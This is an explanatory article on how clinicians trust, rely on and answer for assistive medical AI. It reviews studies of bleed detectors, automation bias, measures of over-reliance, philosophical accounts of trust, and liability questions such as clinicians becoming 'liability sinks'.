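# Trust and Accountability in Assistive Medical AI: The Debate and the Evidence on Clinician Reliance

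## What do trust, reliance and accountability mean when a clinician uses AI?

Assistive medical AI is software that gives a clinician a finding, score or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. It differs from autonomous AI, which makes a clinical decision without a clinician reviewing the case. Assistive AI saves work only if clinicians can accept much of its advice without redoing the analysis, but the clinician usually has to answer for the result, which seems to require checking the advice. Researchers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether these two demands conflict. They also use the terms "trust", "reliance" and "accountability" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

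A patient has a CT scan of the head in an emergency department after a fall. Software flags a suspected bleed inside the skull, but the radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, sees no blood. The flag may be a false alarm, which calcium deposits, tumours and blurring from movement can all cause. Or the radiologist may have overlooked a small bleed late in a long shift. The radiologist must decide whether to report a bleed. Other doctors will treat the patient based on that report, and the radiologist will have to explain it if it proves wrong.

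Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) counted disagreements like this one in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*. They ran a bleed detector on 2,960 head scans from a German university hospital, whose radiologists had reported them without such software. The detector marked 395 scans, 294 correctly and 101 falsely, and missed 20 bleeds. The radiologists had missed 15 bleeds, 12 of which the detector caught. So when the detector marked a scan that the radiologist had called clear, it was right about one time in nine. A radiologist who always overruled it in these cases would usually have been right, but would have left 12 bleeds unreported. Both may have missed slightly more bleeds than these figures show, because a second radiologist re-examined only the scans on which the report and the detector disagreed, so any bleed that both missed was not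 counted.

### Kinds of assistive AI, and how many physicians use them

The bleed detector is an image reader, a program that looks for particular abnormalities in a scan or photograph. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes using such detectors to assist radiologists as they read scans and to move urgent scans up the queue. Products differ in how much they give the radiologist to check. An early version of the detector in the German study returned one image with a notice that read either "processing completed" or "suspected bleeding". The later version also outlines the suspected blood, so the radiologist can see where to look again, and gives the type of bleed and a confidence score from 50% to 100%.

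A risk-score program uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It may alert a nurse or doctor when the estimate passes a threshold. The clinician has to examine the patient to check the estimate, because the program doesn't mark a spot on an image to re-inspect.

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in text. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used one such service, OpenEvidence. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able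 to spot a bad answer. The researchers counted questions, so the figures don't show what clinicians did with the answers.

According to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, all these tools shift the clinician from producing the diagnosis or the message to the patient to reviewing a draft of it as the "final filter".

Most US physicians now use AI in some form, though more of them use it for reading and paperwork than for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) While 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.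 Daily use has also grown. Doximity, an online network for physicians, surveyed 3,151 physicians between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that 37% used AI at least daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half did by November 2026, according to a newer Doximity survey. All of these figures are self-reported, and members of an online network may take to software more readily than other physicians.

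### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues, uses a definition from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, in which people who trust an agent expect it to help them achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The radiologist is in that situation because nobody yet knows whether there is a bleed, and a mistake could kill the patient and damage the radiologist's career. One influential account adds that trusting something also means monitoring it less.

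Reliance is how the radiologist acts on the mark. Browne and colleagues use the word for asking for a system's advice and call following that advice "compliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) combines the two and treats accepting or rejecting advice as reliance, which is the more common usage in this field.

Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they usually have to measure trust with a questionnaire, and the answers are a poor guide to behaviour. A radiologist who distrusts an AI detection tool may have to use it anyway because the hospital has built it into the reading list. Another may trust the tool because it tends to agree with their own judgement, and Raees and Papangelis point out that this kind of trust can grow without any assessment of the advice.

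The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the AI is for the case at hand, rather than simply more trust. In the German hospital, about three marks in four were correct. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a different product on 844 emergency scans from a Danish hospital. The software found 55 of 63 bleeds but raised 203 false alarms, so only about one mark in five was correct. (The scans date from 2021, and the maker has since released a version with better reported accuracy.) A radiologist who trusted the marks equally in both hospitals would be badly calibrated in at least one. Reliability also varied within the Danish hospital. Seven of the eight missed bleeds were small, at about six millimetres or less, and most false alarms came from thickened membranes or calcium deposits.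 A well-calibrated radiologist there would doubt a mark on a calcium deposit and would take little reassurance from an unmarked scan when worried about a very small bleed.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust too broadly. The idea comes from studies of industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to use a machine, and it assumes that someone can tell whether the machine's output was correct. When an AI system flags a bleed, someone usually can tell, if only later. When an LLM advises on whether a frail patient should have an operation, the answer depends partly on what the patient wants from treatment, so there may be no correct output for trust to match. The objection seems right for such advice, but it only slightly weakens the case for using calibration as a standard in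 detecting disease.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

The decision is the radiologist's own, whichever way it goes. Browne and colleagues hold that clinicians who work alongside AI remain responsible for what they decide, and the methods of measuring reliance that Raees and Papangelis review are all based on the same assumption. But "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose the radiologist reports no bleed, the patient collapses the next morning, and a second scan shows blood.

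Accountability means that the radiologist has to explain and answer for the decision to the family, the hospital, a regulator or a court, even if the decision was sensible. Moral responsibility concerns whether the radiologist deserves blame, which depends on what they knew, how carefully they looked and what was possible in the time available. It exists whether or not anybody asks for an explanation. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is one form of accountability. In malpractice cases, courts usually judge it by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done.

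Accountability, blame and legal liability often do not coincide. If a radiologist studies the area the AI marked but misses a bleed that most colleagues would also have missed, the radiologist has an error to account for, but may deserve no blame and owe no money. A radiologist who dismisses the mark without opening the images has behaved badly even if the patient turns out to be healthy, but there is no harm for a court to compensate. A hospital may also have to pay for an error that no single person deserves blame for.

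### How to measure reliance

Once the true state of the patient is known, each piece of advice falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance (*a*) | Under-reliance (*b*) |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (*c*) | Appropriate rejection (*d*) |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and its rate is the share of wrong advice that the clinician accepted, *c* / (*c* + *d*). Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and its rate is the share of right advice that the clinician rejected, *b* / (*a* + *b*).

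A simpler measure is how often the clinician agrees with the AI, or (*a* + *c*) divided by all cases. It is easy to collect because nobody has to find out who was right, but for the same reason it measures neither error. For example, three radiologists might each read 100 scans with software that is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| Radiologist | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Correct reports |
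|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 2 | 80% | 2.5% | 10% | 96 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 80% | 12.5% | 50% | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 100% | 60 |

All three agree with the software equally often. Radiologist A improves on it greatly, B does no better than the software would have done alone, and C does much worse. (The last column assumes a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one.)

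If *r* is the share of advice that is right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate, then agreement equals *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)*O*. Different combinations of *U* and *O* can therefore produce the same agreement rate, even when *r* is the same. Agreement also depends on the software's accuracy. If the software improved from 80% to 95% right and radiologist B's error rates stayed the same, B's agreement would rise from 80% to about 86%. Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about the switch rate, which counts how often people change their minds after seeing the advice, regardless of whether they should have.

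The two rates do not separate influence from coincidence. If radiologist B would have made the same ten mistakes without any software, the table still records ten cases of over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. Many experimenters therefore ask participants for a decision first, then show the advice and allow a revision. They can then take the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and count how often people who began wrong switched to the AI's right answer and how often people who began right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design. Everyday practice seldom allows it, because if a mark is already on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan, there is no record of what he or she would have thought without it.

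Both rates also require a known right answer for every case, which is why much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants judge written or simulated cases rather than real patients. In 20 of the same 22 experiments, the participants were novices at the task, so findings from this general literature should be applied to doctors only with caution.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it, since a clinician can weigh all the evidence sensibly and still accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

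The idea comes from aviation. As airlines automated more of the cockpit to reduce human error, psychologists who worked with NASA noticed that automation made new errors possible. In *Automation*, a report to the agency, Skitka distinguished two of them. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not alert them to it.

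In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave them instructions. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, an over-reliance rate of about 65%.

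They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so low trust on a questionnaire went together with heavy reliance in practice. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The participants were undergraduates at a desktop computer, not pilots, so the exact rates are a poor forecast for any profession. But the comparison between the two groups is good evidence that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have caught.

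*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts how researchers later documented automation bias in clinical decision support. The radiologist reading the head scan would make a commission error by changing the report from clear to "bleed" only because of the mark. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* raises this worry, that clinicians may reverse a correct decision they have already made. The radiologist would make an omission error by missing a bleed on a different scan because it carried no mark. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes the habit behind this error, which is to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as positive reassurance.

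The absence of a flag therefore counts as advice too, and following it when it is wrong also belongs in the over-reliance cell. The German detector was wrong on 121 scans. On 101 it raised a false alarm, which could lead the radiologist into a commission error, and on 20 it missed a bleed, which could lead to an omission error. A false alarm may lead a doctor to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient, while a missed bleed may lead a doctor to give that drug to someone who is already bleeding. A single over-reliance rate for all 121 scans would mostly measure how the radiologist handled false alarms, and it could be low even for someone who missed all 20 bleeds.

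Frequent false alarms can also lead a clinician to rely on a system too little. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives the example of a ward nurse who has seen so many false sepsis alerts that she dismisses them by reflex, and a less experienced colleague who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing. The nurse is at risk of under-reliance and the colleague has made an omission error, possibly with the same software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both commission and omission errors as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the system. In practice, the clinician hands over only the judgement, and the colleague would still have to explain the delay.

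## Why might trusting the AI and answering for it conflict?

A short argument captures the worry that trust and accountability pull against each other.

1. To trust an AI system is to rely on it with little monitoring.
2. To answer for a decision, a clinician must be able to check what the decision rests on.
3. So the more a clinician trusts the system, the less he or she can answer for decisions made with it.

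Philosophers dispute this definition of trust, and the claim about checking holds only on some readings of "answer for" and "check".

### Trust as reduced monitoring

The definition belongs to a tradition that treats supervision as a sign of missing trust. For example, a parent who phones the babysitter every ten minutes does not trust the babysitter. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò applied the idea to AI in 2020, and Ferrario and Loi developed it for physicians in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022). They define monitoring as anything a physician does to check whether an output is right after deciding to rely on the system, such as discussing it with a colleague or looking into the quality of the data. A physician can monitor less with or without good grounds for believing in the system, which gives four types.

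| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds for believing the AI trustworthy** | Trained physician who knows its error patterns | Careful physician who finds it useful but still looks for errors |
| **No such grounds** | Enthusiast won over by colleagues or a smooth interface | Sceptic who started last week and has never used it |

Only the physicians in the left-hand column trust the AI in this sense. They behave alike on a given morning, but they would not be equally able to answer a family who asked about a missed bleed. The trained physician can explain why she relied on the tool, because she has used it many times and discussed its logic with the engineers who designed it, while the enthusiast can only say that colleagues liked it. Past checking therefore provides part of an answer even for a case that nobody checked. The argument counts only checks on the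 case at hand, so it overstates its conclusion.

Ferrario and Loi add that reduced monitoring counts as fully warranted trust only if the physician's belief in the system causes it. A radiologist might have read good test results for the system but skip the checks because the reading list is too long, while wishing there were time for them. This would not meet the condition. Some of what looks like trust in a busy department may be unwilling reliance of this kind.

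Other definitions of trust are compatible with checking. Lee and See define trust as an expectation of help in an uncertain situation, so a radiologist can trust the software and still examine every mark. Even if everyone adopted that definition, radiologists would still face a practical conflict, because relying on the software without checking would save them time but leave them to explain reports they had not examined.

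### What answering for a decision requires

Radiologists are accountable for every report they sign, whether or not they checked it, so trusting the software does not reduce their accountability. Nickel (2022) argues in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that if trust is only a clinician's decision to stop monitoring, then "she has only herself to blame if it proves unwise". A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* likewise held that if a colleague leaves a judgement to the machine and the patient dies by suicide, the colleague is still at fault.

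Trusting the AI leaves a clinician with fewer reasons to give for a decision. A radiologist who looked at the marked area can describe what was there, while one who didn't look can say only that the software is usually right. The argument that trusting the AI conflicts with answering for it therefore works better as a claim about the quality of the answer, because the more a clinician trusts the AI, the less he or she can say about the particular patient.

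"Check" is also ambiguous. If checking meant following the computation from scan to output, nobody could answer for using most modern AI. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reject that requirement. Physicians already answer for using MRI scanners they could not fully explain, because they understand the scanners well enough to be in control of them. The comparison fits a bleed detector that outlines the suspected blood better than it fits a sepsis score, because the doctor interprets a scanner's image, whereas the score is already an interpretation.

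A radiologist who trusts an AI's mark without opening the images must explain that omission, because he or she could have checked. That ability may not last, though. AHRQ warns that a radiologist who reads with AI for long enough may lose confidence or proficiency in reading without it.

### Where the saved time comes from

In a hypothetical example, software reads 1,000 scans and misreads 30. The radiologist can check each scan fully, glance at it, or accept the software's reading without looking at the scan.

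| Review of 1,000 scans | Time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, 5 minutes a scan | about 83 hours | 18 | 12 |
| Glance, 1 minute a scan | about 17 hours | 6 | 24 |
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 30 |

The radiologist answers for all 30 scans in every row. Moving from full checks to glances saves the radiologist about 67 hours of checking and lets 12 more errors through. If an unaided reading also takes five minutes, full checks save no time compared with using no software.

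Of the 83 hours of checking, the radiologist spends about 81 confirming the 970 scans that the software read correctly, without knowing in advance which those are. Someone might understandably stop checking. AHRQ notes the irony that hospitals often bring in AI to lighten mental workload, but clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing its output less carefully. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore".

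Real radiologists can check some scans more carefully than others. Suppose that 24 of the 30 errors fall among 200 scans that the radiologist can tell beforehand are difficult, perhaps because the patient moved. Fully checking only those 200 would take about 17 hours, the same as glancing at every scan. If full checks still caught the same share of errors, they would find about 14 instead of the six found by glancing. Calibrated trust would therefore catch more errors in the same time, but it would not remove the conflict, because the radiologist also signs the reports for the 800 unexamined scans, which contain the other six errors.

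### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Some philosophers think the argument starts with a mistake, because AI is not the kind of thing that anyone can trust. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but doesn't trust her. A chronically ill man in unusual pain both relies on and trusts the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years.

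Hatherley finds two explanations in the philosophical literature of how trust differs from reliance. In the first, trusting people means believing that they have the right motives, such as goodwill towards us. In the second, it means holding that they ought to do what we are counting on them to do, and so deserve blame if they fail us. Software meets neither condition, because it has no motives and it would be misguided to blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would look instead to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley observes that we can be supremely confident that the sun will rise without trusting it to. The practical worry is that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it, and patients will depend more and more on something that cannot care about them.

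Ryan's version of the objection, as Nickel summarises it, concerns accountability more directly. It holds that treating software as an object of trust assigns it responsibility it cannot bear, and so lets the people who developed and installed it off too lightly.

Defenders of trust in AI make their case without claiming that software has goodwill. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò argue that trust requires no human qualities in the thing trusted, because a doctor can reduce monitoring of a machine as well as of a person. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. *Intentional machines* attributes the motives that software lacks to the people who made the system, whose intentions it carries.

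Nickel's reply better explains who owes what to whom. A doctor who used to decide from experience whether a fragile patient should have a certain intervention might now decide largely by a colour-coded risk score. In Nickel's terms, the doctor has given the software discretionary authority, meaning the authority to settle a question that no rule settles beforehand. This counts as trust if the doctor does it because the software is supposed to answer that question well and can be expected to. The software cannot owe the doctor anything, but the people who built and installed it take on an obligation to make sure it answers well when they invite the doctor's trust. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts settled on a similar definition of trust and agreed that only well-grounded trust should be promoted.

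The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, since neither side would hold software responsible, but it still matters to the clinician. If trust is only reduced monitoring, a doctor who trusted a bad product has nobody else to blame, whereas if Nickel is right, that doctor has a grievance against the company that invited the trust. Hatherley could answer that this is trust in the company, a possibility Nickel deliberately leaves open. A more serious difficulty is that the company's obligation is a moral one, which the doctor has no means of enforcing.

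### What could take the place of checking

Enforceable rules might give clinicians grounds to rely on AI output they have not checked, much as drug approval lets doctors prescribe a drug without retesting it. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Before and beyond trust* that trusting leaves people vulnerable, and that efforts to raise public trust in medical AI distract from the work of making it deserve that trust. They want strong law and regulation to secure reliance first. Trust could then grow from a long record of problems being fixed.

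However, Shefali Patil, an organisational psychologist, says in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that regulation always lags behind technology, and clinicians are already using these products. Approval also concerns a product's overall performance, so a radiologist cannot rely on it to determine whether the mark on a particular scan is blood or calcium.

Durán and Jongsma would let a track record do much of the work. On their view, called computational reliabilism, physicians are justified in believing the output of a system that nobody can see into if the system is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

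- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- analysis of whether results reflect the core of the model or are a by-product of how someone built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has such evidence behind it, staff have good reason to trust its doses. They think an explanation of the output adds less than people hope, because the program that generates the explanation is usually as opaque as the one it explains.

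They do not conclude that doctors should simply act on the output. Suppose an algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. A justified belief about the risk therefore does not settle the treatment, and somebody has to weigh the harms and be ready to defend the choice. This weakens the original argument considerably, because a doctor could accept the prediction without checking it and still give full reasons for the treatment.

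Those reasons are only as good as the prediction, and the same system can perform differently in different places. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, which advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A doctor whose own hospital has never tested the system is relying on evidence from patients elsewhere.

Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, think researchers have focused too much on one user and one system. In ethnographic studies, they observed people at work in breast cancer screening and in the meetings where specialists from several fields plan cancer treatment. They describe staff making themselves accountable to each other and to the organisation as part of their ordinary work, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Staff do this by continually showing colleagues that they are competent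 and acting appropriately.

Colleagues with similar training can usually see why a person did something without asking for an explanation. When they do ask, the person can fit the explanation to the listener and reword it until it is understood. A fixed, written account is easier to produce but adapts badly to the situation. Procter and colleagues describe a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, where the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner found patient files full of gaps. The files were poor statistical records, but staff could read them easily if they knew the patients, the people who wrote the files and the clinic's routines. By the same reasoning, an explanation that satisfies a software engineer may not help much in a cancer meeting, where the clinician has to turn the AI's output into an account that colleagues will accept.

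If trust depends on the organisation, a radiologist need not be the only safeguard. One doctor in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes a two-step system in which an assistant and a senior physician both review the findings. But a second reader takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Fieldwork of this kind can also show how staff sustain trust in one another without showing that this trust makes their diagnoses more accurate.

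The patient is outside the organisation and usually has to trust the doctor and the AI as a pair. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is on average more accurate than doctors with similar experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the photograph that most influenced the AI lie well away from the lesion, so the doctor reasonably overrules it. The explanation made the pair more reliable by prompting the doctor to monitor the AI more, which on Ferrario and Loi's definition means trusting it less. They conclude that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust clinicians not to trust the AI completely. Experiments would have to show whether doctors do use explanations this way.

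In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewees connected their trust in the AI with good care in the past and with the involvement of accountable professionals. If patients accept the AI because they assume a doctor is checking it, that reason no longer holds once the doctor trusts the AI enough to stop checking.

### Blame without control

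A clinician may be able to answer for a decision and still object to being the only one who has to. In 2019, Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine, arguing that clinicians risk absorbing liability for AI as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat in electronics. In their example, software reads a diabetic patient's coded records and recommends starting insulin, and the doctor can accept the recommendation or make a different decision. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional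 to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. Yet the doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its recommendation may make the doctor doubt their own sound judgement.

Lawton and colleagues compare this doctor with the driver of a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. Doctors normally have more time, so the comparison doesn't apply to most medical software. It does apply in a hospital where doctors are allowed to overrule the AI but don't have time to do so.

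The 1,000 scans help show who deserves blame for which errors. Suppose a full check catches everything a glance would. The radiologist would then catch six of the 30 errors at a glance and 12 more with a full check, and would miss the last 12 either way. The radiologist has to answer for all 30, but can hardly deserve blame for the 12 that even a full check misses. Blame is harder to assign for the 12 that only a full check would catch. They are largely the radiologist's fault if the radiologist could have checked properly and chose to glance, but much of the fault is the hospital's if it scheduled one minute per scan.

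Employers often pay the damages when a clinician is sued, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the lawsuit still harms the clinician personally and professionally, and that developers who escape liability have little reason to improve a product beyond what is profitable. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harming a patient can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, and that learning from the mistake is one thing that helps them. If nobody can work out why the AI erred, the only lesson for the clinician may be to stop using it.

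In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* viewpoint, Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers described the resulting pressure as an "almost superhuman" burden, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors and also to know when to override it. Doctors will have to explain why they rejected good advice, and they will be responsible if they follow bad advice because the machine can't be held responsible. Patil points out that doctors do not choose the systems their hospitals buy, and that vendors do not reveal how the algorithms work. In Texas McCombs' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Myers likens the demand to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

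The three authors want hospitals to take more of the burden off doctors. They suggest checklists for evaluating AI advice, records of which uses turned out well, and simulated cases for doctors to practise on. Their account of the problem is persuasive, but their prediction that it will cause burnout and more errors is less well supported. Patil acknowledges that the evidence on anxious second-guessing comes from research on decision-making in general, and that the three are extrapolating from it to doctors.

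### Someone who can refuse

However, somebody at the bedside has to be able to refuse the AI's advice. The diabetes software works from the coded record, which may not show that the patient is frightened of injections, or has nobody at home to help if the insulin causes a dangerous drop in blood sugar. The doctor can find this out and reject the advice. If doctors have that power, it seems right that they should answer for how they use it. Both the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI must stay in a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board (2026).

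Lawton and colleagues also want clinicians to keep the final decision, with software that makes it more truly their own. Instead of recommending insulin, a program could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the options. A more advanced system could join the discussion. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for decisions they understand and control. That seems the right test of the bedside argument in general, which justifies holding doctors responsible when they have the information and time to refuse the AI's advice, but becomes an excuse for blaming them when they have neither.

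A newer argument is that a physician's power to refuse the AI's advice may itself do harm. In a 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that autonomous AI superior to physicians will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. Two of the co-authors, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, fund or run ventures in this field. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse.

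This could happen in the example of the 1,000 scans, which assumed that a full check never makes a correct reading wrong. If the radiologist wrongly overturned 2% of the 970 correct outputs, that would add about 19 errors, more than the 18 that the check caught.

This objection is strongest where there is a right answer that the doctor might overrule. Greater accuracy would not settle whether to give a premature baby antibiotics before symptoms appear, or whether to start insulin in a patient who dreads it, because those decisions depend partly on what the family or the patient is willing to risk. Whether a head scan shows a bleed does have a right answer. If a false alarm and a missed bleed were equally harmful, a veto would be worth having only if radiologists were right more than half the time when they used it. The German radiologists would have met that standard on the scans they had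 called clear.

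## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

A clinician's power to refuse AI advice protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the advice is wrong. To test this, researchers give clinicians scans or written cases, knowingly attach wrong advice to some, and count how many clinicians get those cases wrong. In most groups tested, clinicians got about half to four-fifths of those cases wrong. They would have made some of these mistakes without any advice, and the experiments usually include more wrong advice than a good product would give. The figures therefore measure how easily wrong advice can mislead clinicians, not how often it does so in ordinary practice.

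### Wrong advice about scans

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 265 physicians from hospitals in the US and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight patients using a chest X-ray, a short case description and advice that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

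The radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. Believing the advice came from AI rather than a person made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from AI, but it affected their diagnoses just as much. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

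Individual physicians' results also varied. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of their wrongly advised cases wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues concluded that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but two cases per doctor are too few to establish that. The radiologists' percentages imply that they were right on about half of these cases overall. If each radiologist had had an even chance on each case, about a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. There is better evidence that the effect of wrong advice depends on the X-ray. Wrong advice led to many errors when the abnormality was in a place where readers often miss one, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

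Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

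| Radiologists | Correct category with right advice | Correct category with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital could not have told from those cases which radiologists were most at risk of following wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the software when it overstated how suspicious an image was, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

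A wrong category does not always lead to the wrong care, because neighbouring categories can call for the same next step. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, therefore grouped the categories by the next step they call for. It counted an answer as automation bias only if the answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, since a radiologist can be wrong in some other way. Counting exact categories, as Dratsch and colleagues did, probably makes wrong advice look more harmful to patients than it would be.

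Both experiments also exaggerate the effect because they had no unaided readings for comparison. Two smaller experiments give an idea of how many errors readers would have made anyway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 MRI scans of blood vessels in the brain, reading every scan both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers failed to call the scan normal in 23 of 30 readings. They also failed in 11 of 30 readings of the same scans without AI, so the false alarms accounted for only about half of the 23 errors.

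The second experiment used the real errors of a commercial product. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked 10 mammogram readers to interpret 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with the AI. The team chose the cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader using the AI detected 39% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 71% unaided. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers had the AI. That fits the idea that readers search less when the AI marks nothing, although the change in gaze was much smaller than the drop in detection.

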